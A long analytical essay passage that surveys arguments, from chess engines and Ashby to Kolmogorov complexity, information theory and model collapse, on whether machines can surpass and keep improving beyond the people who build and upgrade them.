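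An essay on Overcoming Bias shows that a few tests contribute little. An engineer who tries four promising designs and keeps the best gets at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information from the tests. Nearly all the selection happened earlier, when the engineer thought of four designs worth trying. This seriously limits progress when each test means building a factory or running a clinical trial, but much less when a computer can run thousands of tests an hour. Nautilus describes how programs learned to play Go at a professional level partly by playing out many random games from a position to see which moves tended to win, and AlphaGo Zero later trained on games against itself.

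In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby accepted that machines have a limit but argued that people share it, because neither a person nor a computer can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. On this view, Samuel's sentence is correct if "put in" includes everything the machine learns from the world and from its own trials. People are only one source of this information, so their ability does not necessarily limit the machine's.

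### Chess engines

Chess engines, programs that choose chess moves, are a good test of whether a machine can exceed the people who upgrade it, because people have upgraded them for decades and both engines and human players have ratings. Claude Shannon thought in February 1950 that such a program might beat its designer. In a passage reprinted as Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), he added that a "sufficiently nettled" designer could easily weaken the machine's play. Such a designer would have complete control over the machine while being worse than it at chess.

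World champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Engineers upgraded it, and in May 1997 it beat him 3.5–2.5. In *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2018), Piero Scaruffi complains that the match was unfair because IBM's team had information about Kasparov's play while he knew nothing of Deep Blue's, and because the engineers kept adjusting the program during the match. His complaint is a reason to give the team much of the credit. But it also makes the match a better counterexample to the claim that a machine cannot exceed those who upgrade it, since Deep Blue relied on people between games and still played better than any of them.

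Engines have since moved much further ahead. The highest rating that any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014, and the volunteers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists put the best engines at roughly 3,600. In the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is *d* points lower than the opponent's should score this share of the points, with a draw worth half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

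For a gap of 718 points, this comes to 0.016 points per game, or between one and two points in a hundred games. Engines earn their ratings mainly against one another, so engine and human ratings may not be exactly comparable. Even if the true gap were 400 points, Carlsen at his peak would score only about nine points in a hundred games.

People can upgrade a program that plays far better than they do, as they have with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Anyone can propose a change. Volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one, and the maintainers adopt the change if the results are good enough. A change worth two rating points raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.3%. If two-thirds of the games are draws, it takes around 40,000 games for that gain to be twice the typical error from luck. A hundred such changes would add 200 points if the gains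 added up, and the new version would score about 76% against the old one.

The contributor needs an idea for the change but does not need to recognise the better moves it leads to. Thousands of games test whether the change is an improvement, which no contributor can judge unaided. This is Ashby's mechanism with people supplying much of the variation, and it has improved the machine without making it independent of them.

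### The clock

Scaruffi accepts that Deep Blue became better at chess than its creators, but he isn't impressed. He notes that many tools outperform humans at specific tasks. A medieval clock could keep time better than any human brain, but nobody concluded that it was more intelligent than the clockmaker.

He is right that surpassing people at one task is very different from surpassing them in general. The chess program Stockfish, for example, can't write a letter. Success at chess alone doesn't prove that machines will overtake human intelligence, as the clock example shows.

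However, the clock is a counterexample to the claim that dependence creates a ceiling. It needs people to build, repair and improve it, yet it keeps time better than they do. A defender can limit the claim to general intelligence and accept that a machine may surpass the people it depends on at particular tasks. This narrower claim may be true, but it no longer follows from the idea that a cause cannot give what it lacks, because that idea would apply to single abilities as well. The defender now has to explain why people cannot build a machine with more general intelligence than they have, when they can build machines that exceed them in other abilities.

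Scaruffi also asks which player was smarter, given that IBM said Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about three. If intelligence means getting good results from little computation, Kasparov was far smarter. But engines have improved on this measure too. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, scored nine and a half points out of ten in a tournament in Buenos Aires.

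### Evolution, parents and teachers

If the rule about helpers applied to everything, it would apply to people, who get their abilities from evolution, parents and teachers. Yet natural selection, which has no intelligence, produced human brains by much the same process as Ashby's machine, as Ashby himself pointed out. The rule could be limited to intelligent helpers, but people can run the same process and, as Chalmers noted, also have foresight, so it would be odd if their intelligence kept them from producing anything more intelligent than themselves.

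The rule fails in ordinary cases involving parents and teachers. Carlsen learned chess from his father, a keen amateur, and overtook him, though perhaps only after he stopped needing him. That would make this a case of growing independence, like the one Moravec expected for machines. But people also surpass helpers they still need. Isaac Newton needed John Flamsteed's observations to improve his theory of the moon's motion, but Newton was still the better theorist.

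The rule would also prevent human knowledge from growing, because if no pupil could know more than all the teachers put together, each generation would know at most as much as the last. The essay on Overcoming Bias attributes people's ability to solve some problems vastly better than ancestors with the same psychology to culture, which has accumulated the results of many tests. As with Stockfish, the new information came from trying things out.

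No machine can surpass humanity as a whole if that whole includes the machine itself, along with humanity's books, instruments and other computers. This is true by definition, because a part cannot be more capable than a whole that can use it. But it sets no limit on the machine, since humanity's total capability rises whenever the machine improves. Without engines, all the world's grandmasters working together would probably lose to Stockfish, though this has not been tested.

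### Where dependence still matters

A ceiling on a machine's ability is more plausible where human judgement is the only test of its work. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a bridge stands or falls whatever its engineers believe, but no such test exists for a philosophical essay or a plan for the next fifty years. If people train a machine by rating its answers, they may eventually be unable to tell a better answer from one that merely looks better, and their ratings will then stop improving the machine. This ceiling would lie at people's ability to recognise good work, which is often well above their ability to produce it, as with the many readers who can tell a great novel from a bad one but could never write a great one themselves.

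Dependence on human upgrades also affects a machine's growth. Stockfish already plays chess far better than its contributors, but its further improvement depends on how many ideas they have and how many games their computers can play. If they all left tomorrow, it would play as well as it does today, and a little better on faster computers, but its code would stop improving.

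## Philosophical arguments that self-improvement needs something only people supply

Stockfish's reliance on its contributors suggests a weaker claim than the dependence argument. A machine may surpass people at many tasks, and even do most of the work on its own upgrades, but the upgrades will stall unless people contribute something the machine lacks.

Anyone who claims that self-improvement needs something only people supply has to say what that thing is and show that self-improvement fails without it, that no machine could supply it, and that people must keep supplying it. If people need to supply it only once, the machine can keep improving itself without them.

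### Goals

Goals are one candidate for what only people can supply. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) start from a standard philosophical model in which an agent acts on its beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations. A better map makes it easier to reach a destination but can't provide one. To desire something, in this sense, is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about, which need not involve any feeling.

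Jebari and Lundborg conclude that a machine can acquire new beliefs by learning, but that a new desire has to come from a desire it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer. A belief is meant to fit the world, so observation can correct it. Someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window. But seeing that it is dry doesn't show that a wish for rain is mistaken, because the wish is for the world to change.

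They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive. When the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, its hunger produces a desire to eat the salad. The game-playing program AlphaZero desires only a winning position on a digital board. It can derive a desire to move a certain pawn, but that desire is narrower than the original. They argue that a narrow desire can never produce a broader one, so a specialised machine cannot turn itself into a general agent, however good it becomes at its speciality.

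This argument doesn't limit how capable the machine can be. Jebari and Lundborg treat intelligence and agency as separate, and they call AlphaZero superintelligent with regard to its one goal. They also don't claim that only people can supply broad desires. Animals got theirs through natural selection, and programs could in theory get them the same way, though Jebari and Lundborg expect this to be very slow unless researchers guide it.

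The premise about narrow desires is harder to defend than it looks. A student who wants only to pass one exam may come to want money for a tutor, and that desire can direct her behaviour in many situations. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that her desire to pass was broad all along, because with the right beliefs it could have led her to earn, borrow or steal. But then AlphaZero's desire may be broad too. By their definition, a machine that desired a winning position would persuade its opponent to play badly if it knew how. AlphaZero doesn't, because it receives only board positions and produces only moves. Its limits may therefore come from its beliefs and available actions rather than its desire, and Jebari and Lundborg agree that a machine can learn new beliefs.

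They consider a similar objection about a robot lawnmower, which might learn that sticks get in its way and come to want to remove the tree that drops them. They answer that people read broad aims into machines that have narrow instructions. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, follows a rule to change direction when it bumps into something, but it doesn't want a clean room. This answer works well for machines that follow fixed rules, but is less convincing for a machine that compares different ways of reaching an outcome.

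Even if the argument is sound, people have already supplied broad goals. Developers train chatbots to do what users ask, and that goal can direct behaviour in almost any situation a user can describe. Jebari and Lundborg themselves say that a desire to make as many paper clips as possible could produce many new desires. On their account, people may need to supply a productive goal only once.

### Environment and culture

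François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language with a few thousand words and never learned to read. Chollet concluded that improving an AI's "brain" would achieve little unless its surroundings improved too.

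Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but argues that this doesn't show it needs a lot. If an AI can learn to control an octopus's body in three days, its need for practice hardly slows it down.

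Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He took this to mean that there is no general intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems contain no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with predictions of coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 works well for only one kind of biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias from *M* heads and *N* tails:

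probability that the next toss is heads = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as 151/227, or about 0.67. The rule can adapt to a coin with any bias, but if the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails, its estimate just settles near one third. A person notices the repetition and predicts each toss. The person can handle more of the patterns that actually occur, so it makes sense to call one mind more general than another, even though neither method is best for every conceivable sequence.

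The coin example doesn't settle whether a machine needs human culture. On that question, Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. He adds that human civilisation also taught itself, since nobody else was there to teach it. But Go has fixed rules and a computer can tell who won, whereas medicine and physics require slow experiments and observation. A better reply for present-day AI is that it already has access to human culture through its training data, which contain a large part of what people have written. It would keep that even if people stopped contributing, but it would miss their later discoveries and the skills that nobody has written down.

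### Collective research

Chollet also argues that no individual could design an intelligence greater than their own. He thinks civilisation as a whole may eventually produce an AI more intelligent than a single human, thanks to billions of people and thousands of years of accumulated books, tools and science. But he argues that such a machine could not then build something greater than itself, "no more than any of us can".

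Yudkowsky replies that Chollet's argument assumes no single system can get much further on a problem than civilisation has with great effort. Deep Blue had already shown this to be false for chess, so Chollet has to explain why designing AI is different. Yudkowsky also cites a game in which Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. The game suggests that people pool their thinking inefficiently, but it is weak evidence about research, because scientists don't have to agree on one move at a time as a chess team does. They can work on thousands of problems separately and use one another's results.

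Chollet also claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had the same computers. He guesses that progress might be fifty times faster, since the researchers would still have to wait for experiments. He has no data for the figure, but it is hard to believe that thinking faster would make no difference.

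The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also rejects the idea that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang argued this in the essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". One of Chiang's examples is a compiler that compiles itself.

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. Suppose programmers write a new compiler that produces faster programs. They first have to translate it with their old compiler, so the new compiler itself runs slowly. When they use it to translate its own code, they get a version that also runs fast. If they do this again, they get the same program back. Translation leaves the compiler's methods unchanged, so any further gain requires a new idea from a programmer.

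The compiler example shows that a program can work on itself without causing an intelligence explosion, but not that the next idea must come from a person. A compiler can't propose ideas, but an AI that writes software can propose changes to a compiler.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Early AI researchers had practical reasons to doubt that programs could keep supplying new ideas. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines what some of them called the "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of thinking that a machine could improve itself indefinitely. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found the field, listed self-improvement as a topic. Over the next fifty years, self-improving programs eventually stopped improving, including Eurisko, which came closer than most to sustained self-improvement. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined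 area, and more general programs learned only when people programmed them.

Hall asks whether there is a level of capability, which he calls "universality", at which a program can improve itself without limit. Being able to build an equal is not enough, since a program could do that forever without building anything better.

He gives several arguments against universality. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI, and people's own learning slows as they mature. He also makes a more theoretical argument about inductive bias, the assumptions a learner makes about which patterns are likely. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but restrict what the learner can discover, so any learner fast enough to be useful may be too narrow to improve forever.

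Against these arguments, Hall cites Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that can find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can run it exactly, but he sees no barrier to better and better approximations. He also argues that if searches for better designs always stalled, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life.

Hall's most compelling argument, in his view, is based on the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may never give up a mistaken assumption. The community outlives its members, and their biases differ, so someone like Alfred Wegener can propose continental drift when nearly everyone else rejects it. This answers the argument from inductive bias, because a community can try many sets of assumptions even if each member is stuck with one. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn, and he reasons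 that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a scientific community of such machines.

Science may have a ceiling that it hasn't reached yet. It has also improved people's knowledge and tools much more than their brains, but this matters less for machines, since better software and hardware count as upgrades. If machines can do what individual researchers do, Hall has a good reply to anyone who says that only people can supply collective research.

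His evidence from failed programs is now much weaker. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that, by October 2026, several leading AI companies were reporting that AI generated most of their new code. But they also found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

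Hall concludes that if people have universality, they can in principle understand anything a machine can, given enough time. Machines might be faster and have larger memories, which would make them superhuman in Vinge's weak sense, but they would not differ from people in kind.

### Copying an expert

Hall expected the need for a community of machine scientists to slow progress down. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, think such a community could form almost at once, because the owners of one expert machine could staff a laboratory with copies of it, an advantage Bostrom also lists. Their one prerequisite is that the machine understands its own design and can work as an AI researcher. A machine that could only do housework wouldn't be enough, because progress would still depend on how fast people think.

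They define the explosion modestly, as a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human intelligence, and allow that most of the gain might come from speed. They therefore don't regard complex software as a barrier, since the machine could keep its software and move to faster hardware. But faster hardware would still depend on the people who make chips, unless machines can take over that work too.

Loosemore and Goertzel also consider whether slow experiments would hold the machine back. They point out that laboratories today complain about a shortage of good researchers. It would be a strange coincidence, they argue, if those laboratories had also reached the limit of how fast anyone can run experiments. That is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but not a thousandfold one. Suppose researchers spend 90% of a project thinking and 10% waiting for results. If they think a thousand times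 faster and the waiting stays the same, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.9/1000 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9

To go much beyond ten, the machine would have to find faster experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel think it might, for example by replacing one slow experiment with several clever small ones.

Self-improvement may not require a machine to understand itself fully. Engineers improve large neural networks without knowing what most of the weights do, and a machine might improve its successors in the same way.

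### Whose self-improvement?

A thousand copies of one expert are not much like Hall's scientific community, because they all start with the same biases. The writer Eryk Salvaggio raises this problem in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), where he asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. He notes that AI agents currently run as many instances of the same training, and he expects a closed group of them to converge on the same tasks and ideas, like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left.

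Suppose a project needs one unusual idea and each researcher has a 1% chance of thinking of it. If a hundred researchers think independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a hundred copies of a model all think alike, the chance is still 1%. For real agents, the chance would fall between these two figures, since copies of a model can give different answers to the same question.

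Salvaggio's evidence includes a test from the summer of 2026, in which agents attempted research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going with approaches that had clearly failed. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a related problem, the "confidence cliff", in which an automated research loop's judgement of what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as its successes accumulate. Neither finding shows that sameness is the cause, because that would require comparing identical agents with a more varied group.

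Developers could add variety by combining models with different training or by giving each agent different experiences. Human scientists also share most of their genes and much of their education, yet they disagree. Salvaggio himself says providing diversity is "not an impossible task", though he thinks it is very different from having a swarm of agents work on tasks a computer can grade.

Whether such a group would be improving *itself* depends on what counts as the self. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain compares an AI's successors to children, so the self need not be one lasting individual. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) uses a rule that fits groups better. An improvement counts as self-improvement if it changes the system that runs the process, including its weights, memory or surrounding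 software, but not if it changes only a separate product.

By that rule, a group of agents could count as the self if they trained better agents that then took over the group's research. Yudkowsky, too, thinks it makes little practical difference whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one, as long as it acts coherently. But the self can't include people, so the agents would have to propose, make, test and adopt the changes themselves.

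Testing may be the hardest of these to take over. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. It ranks these signals by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and finds that self-improvement has been strongest where the signal is most reliable. For the same reason, Salvaggio is cautious about a report on faster progress at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, since many of the report's measures come from tests that a computer can mark. Agents that only grade one another may repeat a shared mistake that they could discover by running experiments, as scientists do.

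Chen and colleagues identify another problem that better tests don't solve, which is choosing what deserves evaluation. Jebari and Lundborg's distinction between beliefs and desires helps explain why. An experiment can show a group of agents that their theory is false, but it can't by itself show them which questions are worth asking. Zittrain suggests that each new AI might refine the definition of "better" for the next, so later generations could be very different from the first. The machines would then have a standard of their own, but people might not regard the results as improvements. If people kept control of the standard for that reason, the machines would depend on people for their aims, though not necessarily for the ability to achieve them.

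## Theorems about programs that improve themselves

Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem was one of several attempts to use mathematics to set limits on self-improvement. Other critics use theorems about complexity, information or self-reference. Nearly everyone accepts the theorems, but they disagree about what the theorems measure and whether humans escape the limits that apply to machines.

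### Complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no description of them is much shorter than the full list. Switching to another programming language changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

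Consider a closed program, one that runs deterministically with no input and no source of randomness. Let *P* be the program together with everything in its memory, and let *P*ₜ be the same thing after *t* steps, by which time it may have rewritten all its own code. Anyone who has *P* and the number *t* can reproduce *P*ₜ by running *P* for *t* steps. So it is possible to print *P*ₜ with the shortest program for *P*, the shortest program for *t* and a fixed routine of *c* bits that does the running. The shortest program for *P*ₜ can't be longer than that combination:

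*K*(*P*ₜ) ≤ *K*(*P*) + *K*(*t*) + *c*

Writing one trillion (10¹²) in binary takes 40 digits, and the routine needs extra bits to show where the number ends. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, uses a code that can write a number of steps *t* and show where it ends in at most log₂ *t* + 2 log₂ log₂ *t* + 1 bits. For a trillion steps, that is about 52 bits, or roughly seven characters of plain text. A machine that had run a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have gained about 133 bits.

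The bound needs the term for *t* because even a program that only counts will, after enough steps, have a long number in its memory. Yudkowsky leaves the term out in *Complexity and Intelligence*, where he writes that no closed system can gain any complexity. His claim holds, up to a constant, for a program that determines its own stopping point, because *t* can then be computed from the program itself.

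In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), the programmer Matt Mahoney asked for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents get no outside information and face no outside test of fitness. He later supplied one, which Roman Yampolskiy describes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), a survey of the limits on such software. The model is an endless series of programs, each of which prints a successor that does better at some numerical goal. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than log *n*, since anyone can reproduce that program from the first one and the number *n*.

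A trivial program satisfies this definition. Suppose program *k* prints *k* × *t* when given a time *t*, and prints program *k* + 1 when asked for its successor. If bigger numbers count as better, the versions keep improving forever, although only one number in the code changes. Mahoney also called his own example "rather trivial". One reply to him, *Re: A model of RSI*, argued that such a program only appears to rewrite itself, because the part that changes could just as well count as data.

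### What complexity leaves out

Yampolskiy infers from Mahoney's proof that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. This doesn't follow, because more knowledge or ability doesn't always require more complexity. AlphaZero began with random weights and learned Go by playing against itself. If its random numbers come from a fixed seed, running its source code can reproduce the millions of trained weights, so their complexity is at most that of the code, the seed and the number of steps. The untrained network plays almost at random and the trained one beats professionals, yet their complexity may differ by a few dozen bits.

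Kolmogorov complexity does not capture this improvement because it does not count how long a program takes to run. Someone with the source code but no trained weights has a superhuman Go player only in the sense that running the code will produce one after a great deal of computation. Complexity can also rise without any gain in ability. Overwriting half of a computer's memory with random bits would increase its complexity enormously and probably stop it working.

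Yudkowsky illustrates the point with an imaginary 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. The simulation never has more than about 400 bits of complexity, far less than its programmer's brain, but the civilisation could solve problems that the programmer could not. A single planet in that universe may have far more complexity than the universe, because a program that prints only the planet has to specify which planet to print. So individual minds inside a closed system can gain complexity even though the whole system does not.

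Legg proved a theorem that does connect complexity with ability. A predictor reads the digits of an endless binary sequence and guesses each one before seeing it, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*. The proof uses a program that runs a given predictor and always outputs the opposite of its guess. The predictor is wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence, which is only slightly more complex than the predictor, so a simple predictor fails to learn some simple sequence.

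Together with the bound on closed programs, this means that a closed program that starts with a million bits will not, in any feasible time, become a predictor that can learn all sequences of up to two million bits. But it may still learn most of the sequences anyone cares about. Legg also shows that one very simple program can learn every sequence that repeats a block of digits, however long and random the block is. The sequences that defeat a predictor are those an opponent builds from the predictor's own code. Someone who could predict a person's guesses in the same way could build a sequence that the person always got wrong.

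Yampolskiy's survey also contains a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it modifies itself and then solves the problem, the modification was part of its method, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof uses "can solve" both for what a program can do now and for what it can do after any amount of further work. The same reasoning would imply that a student who studies for an exam and then passes it learned nothing by studying.

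Input from the world changes the bound itself, which becomes

*K*(*P*ₜ) ≤ *K*(*P*) + *K*(*t*) + *K*(input) + *c*

A camera that delivers a million unpredictable bits a second raises the ceiling by up to 86 billion bits a day. People can supply the input, but so can a thermometer or a telescope. Most of those bits would be noise, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would help much with pure mathematics, because a closed system with enough memory could simulate every possible experience and its own reaction to each. They would help with facts that neither a machine nor a person can work out by thinking alone, such as whether a particular coin landed heads.

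Some measures of complexity are meant to count structure but not noise. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) applies three of them to systems that keep adapting to a changing environment. If anyone can compute in advance when the system will be well adapted, its structure stays within tight bounds at infinitely many of those times. Unbounded growth requires those times to be impossible to compute, with finitely many exceptions. The result mainly limits how well anyone can forecast open-ended improvement.

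### Von Neumann's threshold

In a passage from *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) that Yampolskiy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann describes a critical size for machines that build other machines. Machines below that size build machines simpler than themselves, a process he calls "degenerative", while machines above it can produce others "of higher potentialities".

His design has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller that runs the two in order. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine builds a copy of itself and then gives it a copy of the tape. The tape does not need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. This avoids the infinite regress that Yampolskiy worries about, in which a system needs all its memory to model itself and has none left for the result.

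If the tape also describes some extra device, the offspring will have that device, and all later generations inherit any accidental change to this part of the tape, so the line of machines can become more complicated. This is consistent with the bound on closed programs because the accidents come from outside. Von Neumann also used "complexity" loosely, to mean what a machine can do, and he didn't calculate the critical size for intelligence. His construction proves that a machine need not be more complicated than what it builds. Whether its descendants are better depends on which of them survive, as in Ashby's account of selection. Living things are already above the threshold, with DNA as the tape.

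### Information

The data processing inequality is about information that one thing carries about another. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Suppose *Y* depends on *X*, and someone computes *Z* from *Y* without looking at *X* again. Then

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

The proof is that *Z* adds nothing about *X* once we know *Y*, so *Y* and *Z* together carry exactly as much information about *X* as *Y* does. *Z* alone can't carry more than the pair, and so can't carry more than *Y*. If a photograph is too blurred to distinguish an 8 from a 3 on a number plate, no software can recover the digit from the photograph alone.

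Eric Holloway, an electrical engineer, applies the inequality to AI in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* He argues that AI is a form of processing, so it can only reduce the information in a dataset and needs more data to improve further. In his view, its improvement is then limited by how fast computers can process the data. Because transistors can't shrink forever, he concludes that unlimited self-improving AI is impossible.

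Even if this is right, it doesn't show that machines need people. Instruments collect data too, and a company that can't get better processors can buy more of the existing ones. The inequality also doesn't measure whether a problem has been solved. The product of two large primes contains complete information about both primes, so finding them adds no information, although it may take years of computation.

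Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out a simpler case. A list has *n* places, one of which contains a 1, and a learner can look at only *b* of them. The average information it gets about the position is

log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) × log₂(*n* − *b*)

With 1,024 places, a learner that can check half gets 5.5 bits on average, and one that can check them all gets 10, all of which were in the list from the start. More computation gives the learner access to information it already had, while an experiment adds new information. Zenil and colleagues accept the data processing inequality and say that science needs both kinds of progress.

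### Dembski's oracles

In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, William Dembski, a mathematician and advocate of intelligent design, argues that machines need people. He calls people the "oracles" of language models, using computer science's term for an outside source of answers. He argues that a neural network works in a space with a fixed, finite number of dimensions and produces only combinations of what that space already contains. Creativity, in his view, requires new dimensions. He also cites research on model collapse, the loss of variety in models that train on the output of earlier models.

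A finite number of dimensions doesn't prevent a system from producing something new. Brains have a finite number of neurons, and English writers produce new novels with the same 26 letters. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens at each step, it can produce 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of a thousand tokens, almost none of which anyone has written. Most of them are nonsense, so Ashby's problem of selection remains.

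Dembski makes a more mathematical argument in a 2025 paper, a passage of which appears in *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* (2026). Suppose a treasure hunter on a large island has an overall chance *p* of finding the treasure, and a good map would raise this to *q*. Under Dembski's "law of conservation of information", the chance of getting such a map is at most *p*/*q*. If the hunter gets the map with probability *r*, the overall chance *p* must be at least *r* × *q*, so *r* can't exceed *p*/*q*. When *p* is one in a million and *q* is one in ten, the chance of getting the map is at most one in 100,000. Searching for a guide to the maps doesn't avoid the problem, because the same limit applies to finding the guide.

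*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* concludes from this that an AI's useful information can't exceed what people put in unless a conscious agent intervenes. But the calculation doesn't involve people or consciousness. Surveyors make maps by looking at the island, and a drone with a metal detector could do the same. If the hunter has such a drone, the overall chance of success was higher than one in a million from the start.

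The blog post's answer is that tools such as proof checkers, which verify each step of a mathematical proof, get their intelligence from the people who designed them. They do, but people need to give that help only once, and the checker then goes on rejecting faulty proofs of theorems its designers never thought of.

Dembski recognizes that people might need oracles too. He replies that the physical world may be open to information from "transcendent sources", and that people receive it as a radio receives a symphony. His distinction between people and machines depends on this claim, which no theorem about information supports.

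### Training on its own output

Zenil and colleagues also give a simple proof about closed self-training. Let *Q* be the probabilities that a model gives to different texts, and *R* those of a successor that learns to predict the first model's output. The successor's average error is

*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

Here *H*(*Q*), which the successor can't change, measures how unpredictable the first model's output is. *D*(*Q*‖*R*) measures how far the two models differ. It is never negative and is zero only if they are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

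Real training uses a limited sample, which causes variety to disappear over generations. In the simplest version, each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of *N* outputs from the last. The chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/*N* each generation. If *N* is 100, it halves in 69 generations. Neural networks do more than copy frequencies, so the calculation shows one cause of collapse but doesn't predict its speed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats collapse as a separate problem from poor self-understanding, because even a system with a perfect model of itself would collapse.

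A little outside data can be enough to prevent this. Suppose generation *t* (counting from zero) takes a share 1/(*t* + 2) of its training from a reliable outside source and the rest from the previous model. Although the share shrinks towards zero, so does the error, and only a hundredth of it remains after 99 generations. If the share is 1/(*t* + 2)² instead, the error never falls below half its original size. In this model, the error tends to zero if the shares add up to an unlimited total, and otherwise some of it remains.

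The outside source doesn't have to be human. Zenil and colleagues also count the rules of Go, the measured speed of rewritten code and the verdicts of proof checkers. They write that the problem with a closed loop "is not that humans have left the loop" but that the world has. Their title sounds more pessimistic because it describes self-improvement as "not near" without "symbolic model synthesis". By this they mean building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models, which they accept a neural network could do.

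People who only ever repeat one another's opinions would presumably have a similar problem.

### Prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks for a limit on self-improvement in Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after an observation *D*:

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*)

He finds four ways for a system to predict better. It can apply the rule more accurately, until it applies it perfectly. It can compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior (the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any data), but he argues that it has no intelligent way to choose one. It can also get better data, for which he finds no general bound, though collecting data means interacting with the world. He concludes that a system that changes only its own algorithms will soon stop improving.

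To see how the limit works, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. After ten heads in a row, the probability that it has two heads is 1,024/1,025. This calculation is trivial, so a clever machine has no advantage, and no mind could improve on the answer without more tosses or a look at the coin.

On harder problems, no one comes near the perfect calculation. A scientist with all the published data on a disease might still not find the best explanation, because there are too many hypotheses to consider. Benthall's limit on accuracy could therefore be far above the human level. Benthall says his argument is not decisive. All four limits also apply to people, who can't change their hardware much either.

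Solomonoff induction, which gave Hall grounds for optimism about machine learning, mixes the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Any mixture that gives a predictor weight *w* assigns each sequence at least *w* times the probability that the predictor does. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the predictor's by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, however long the sequence is. For a weight of 0.1, this limit is 3.32 bits.

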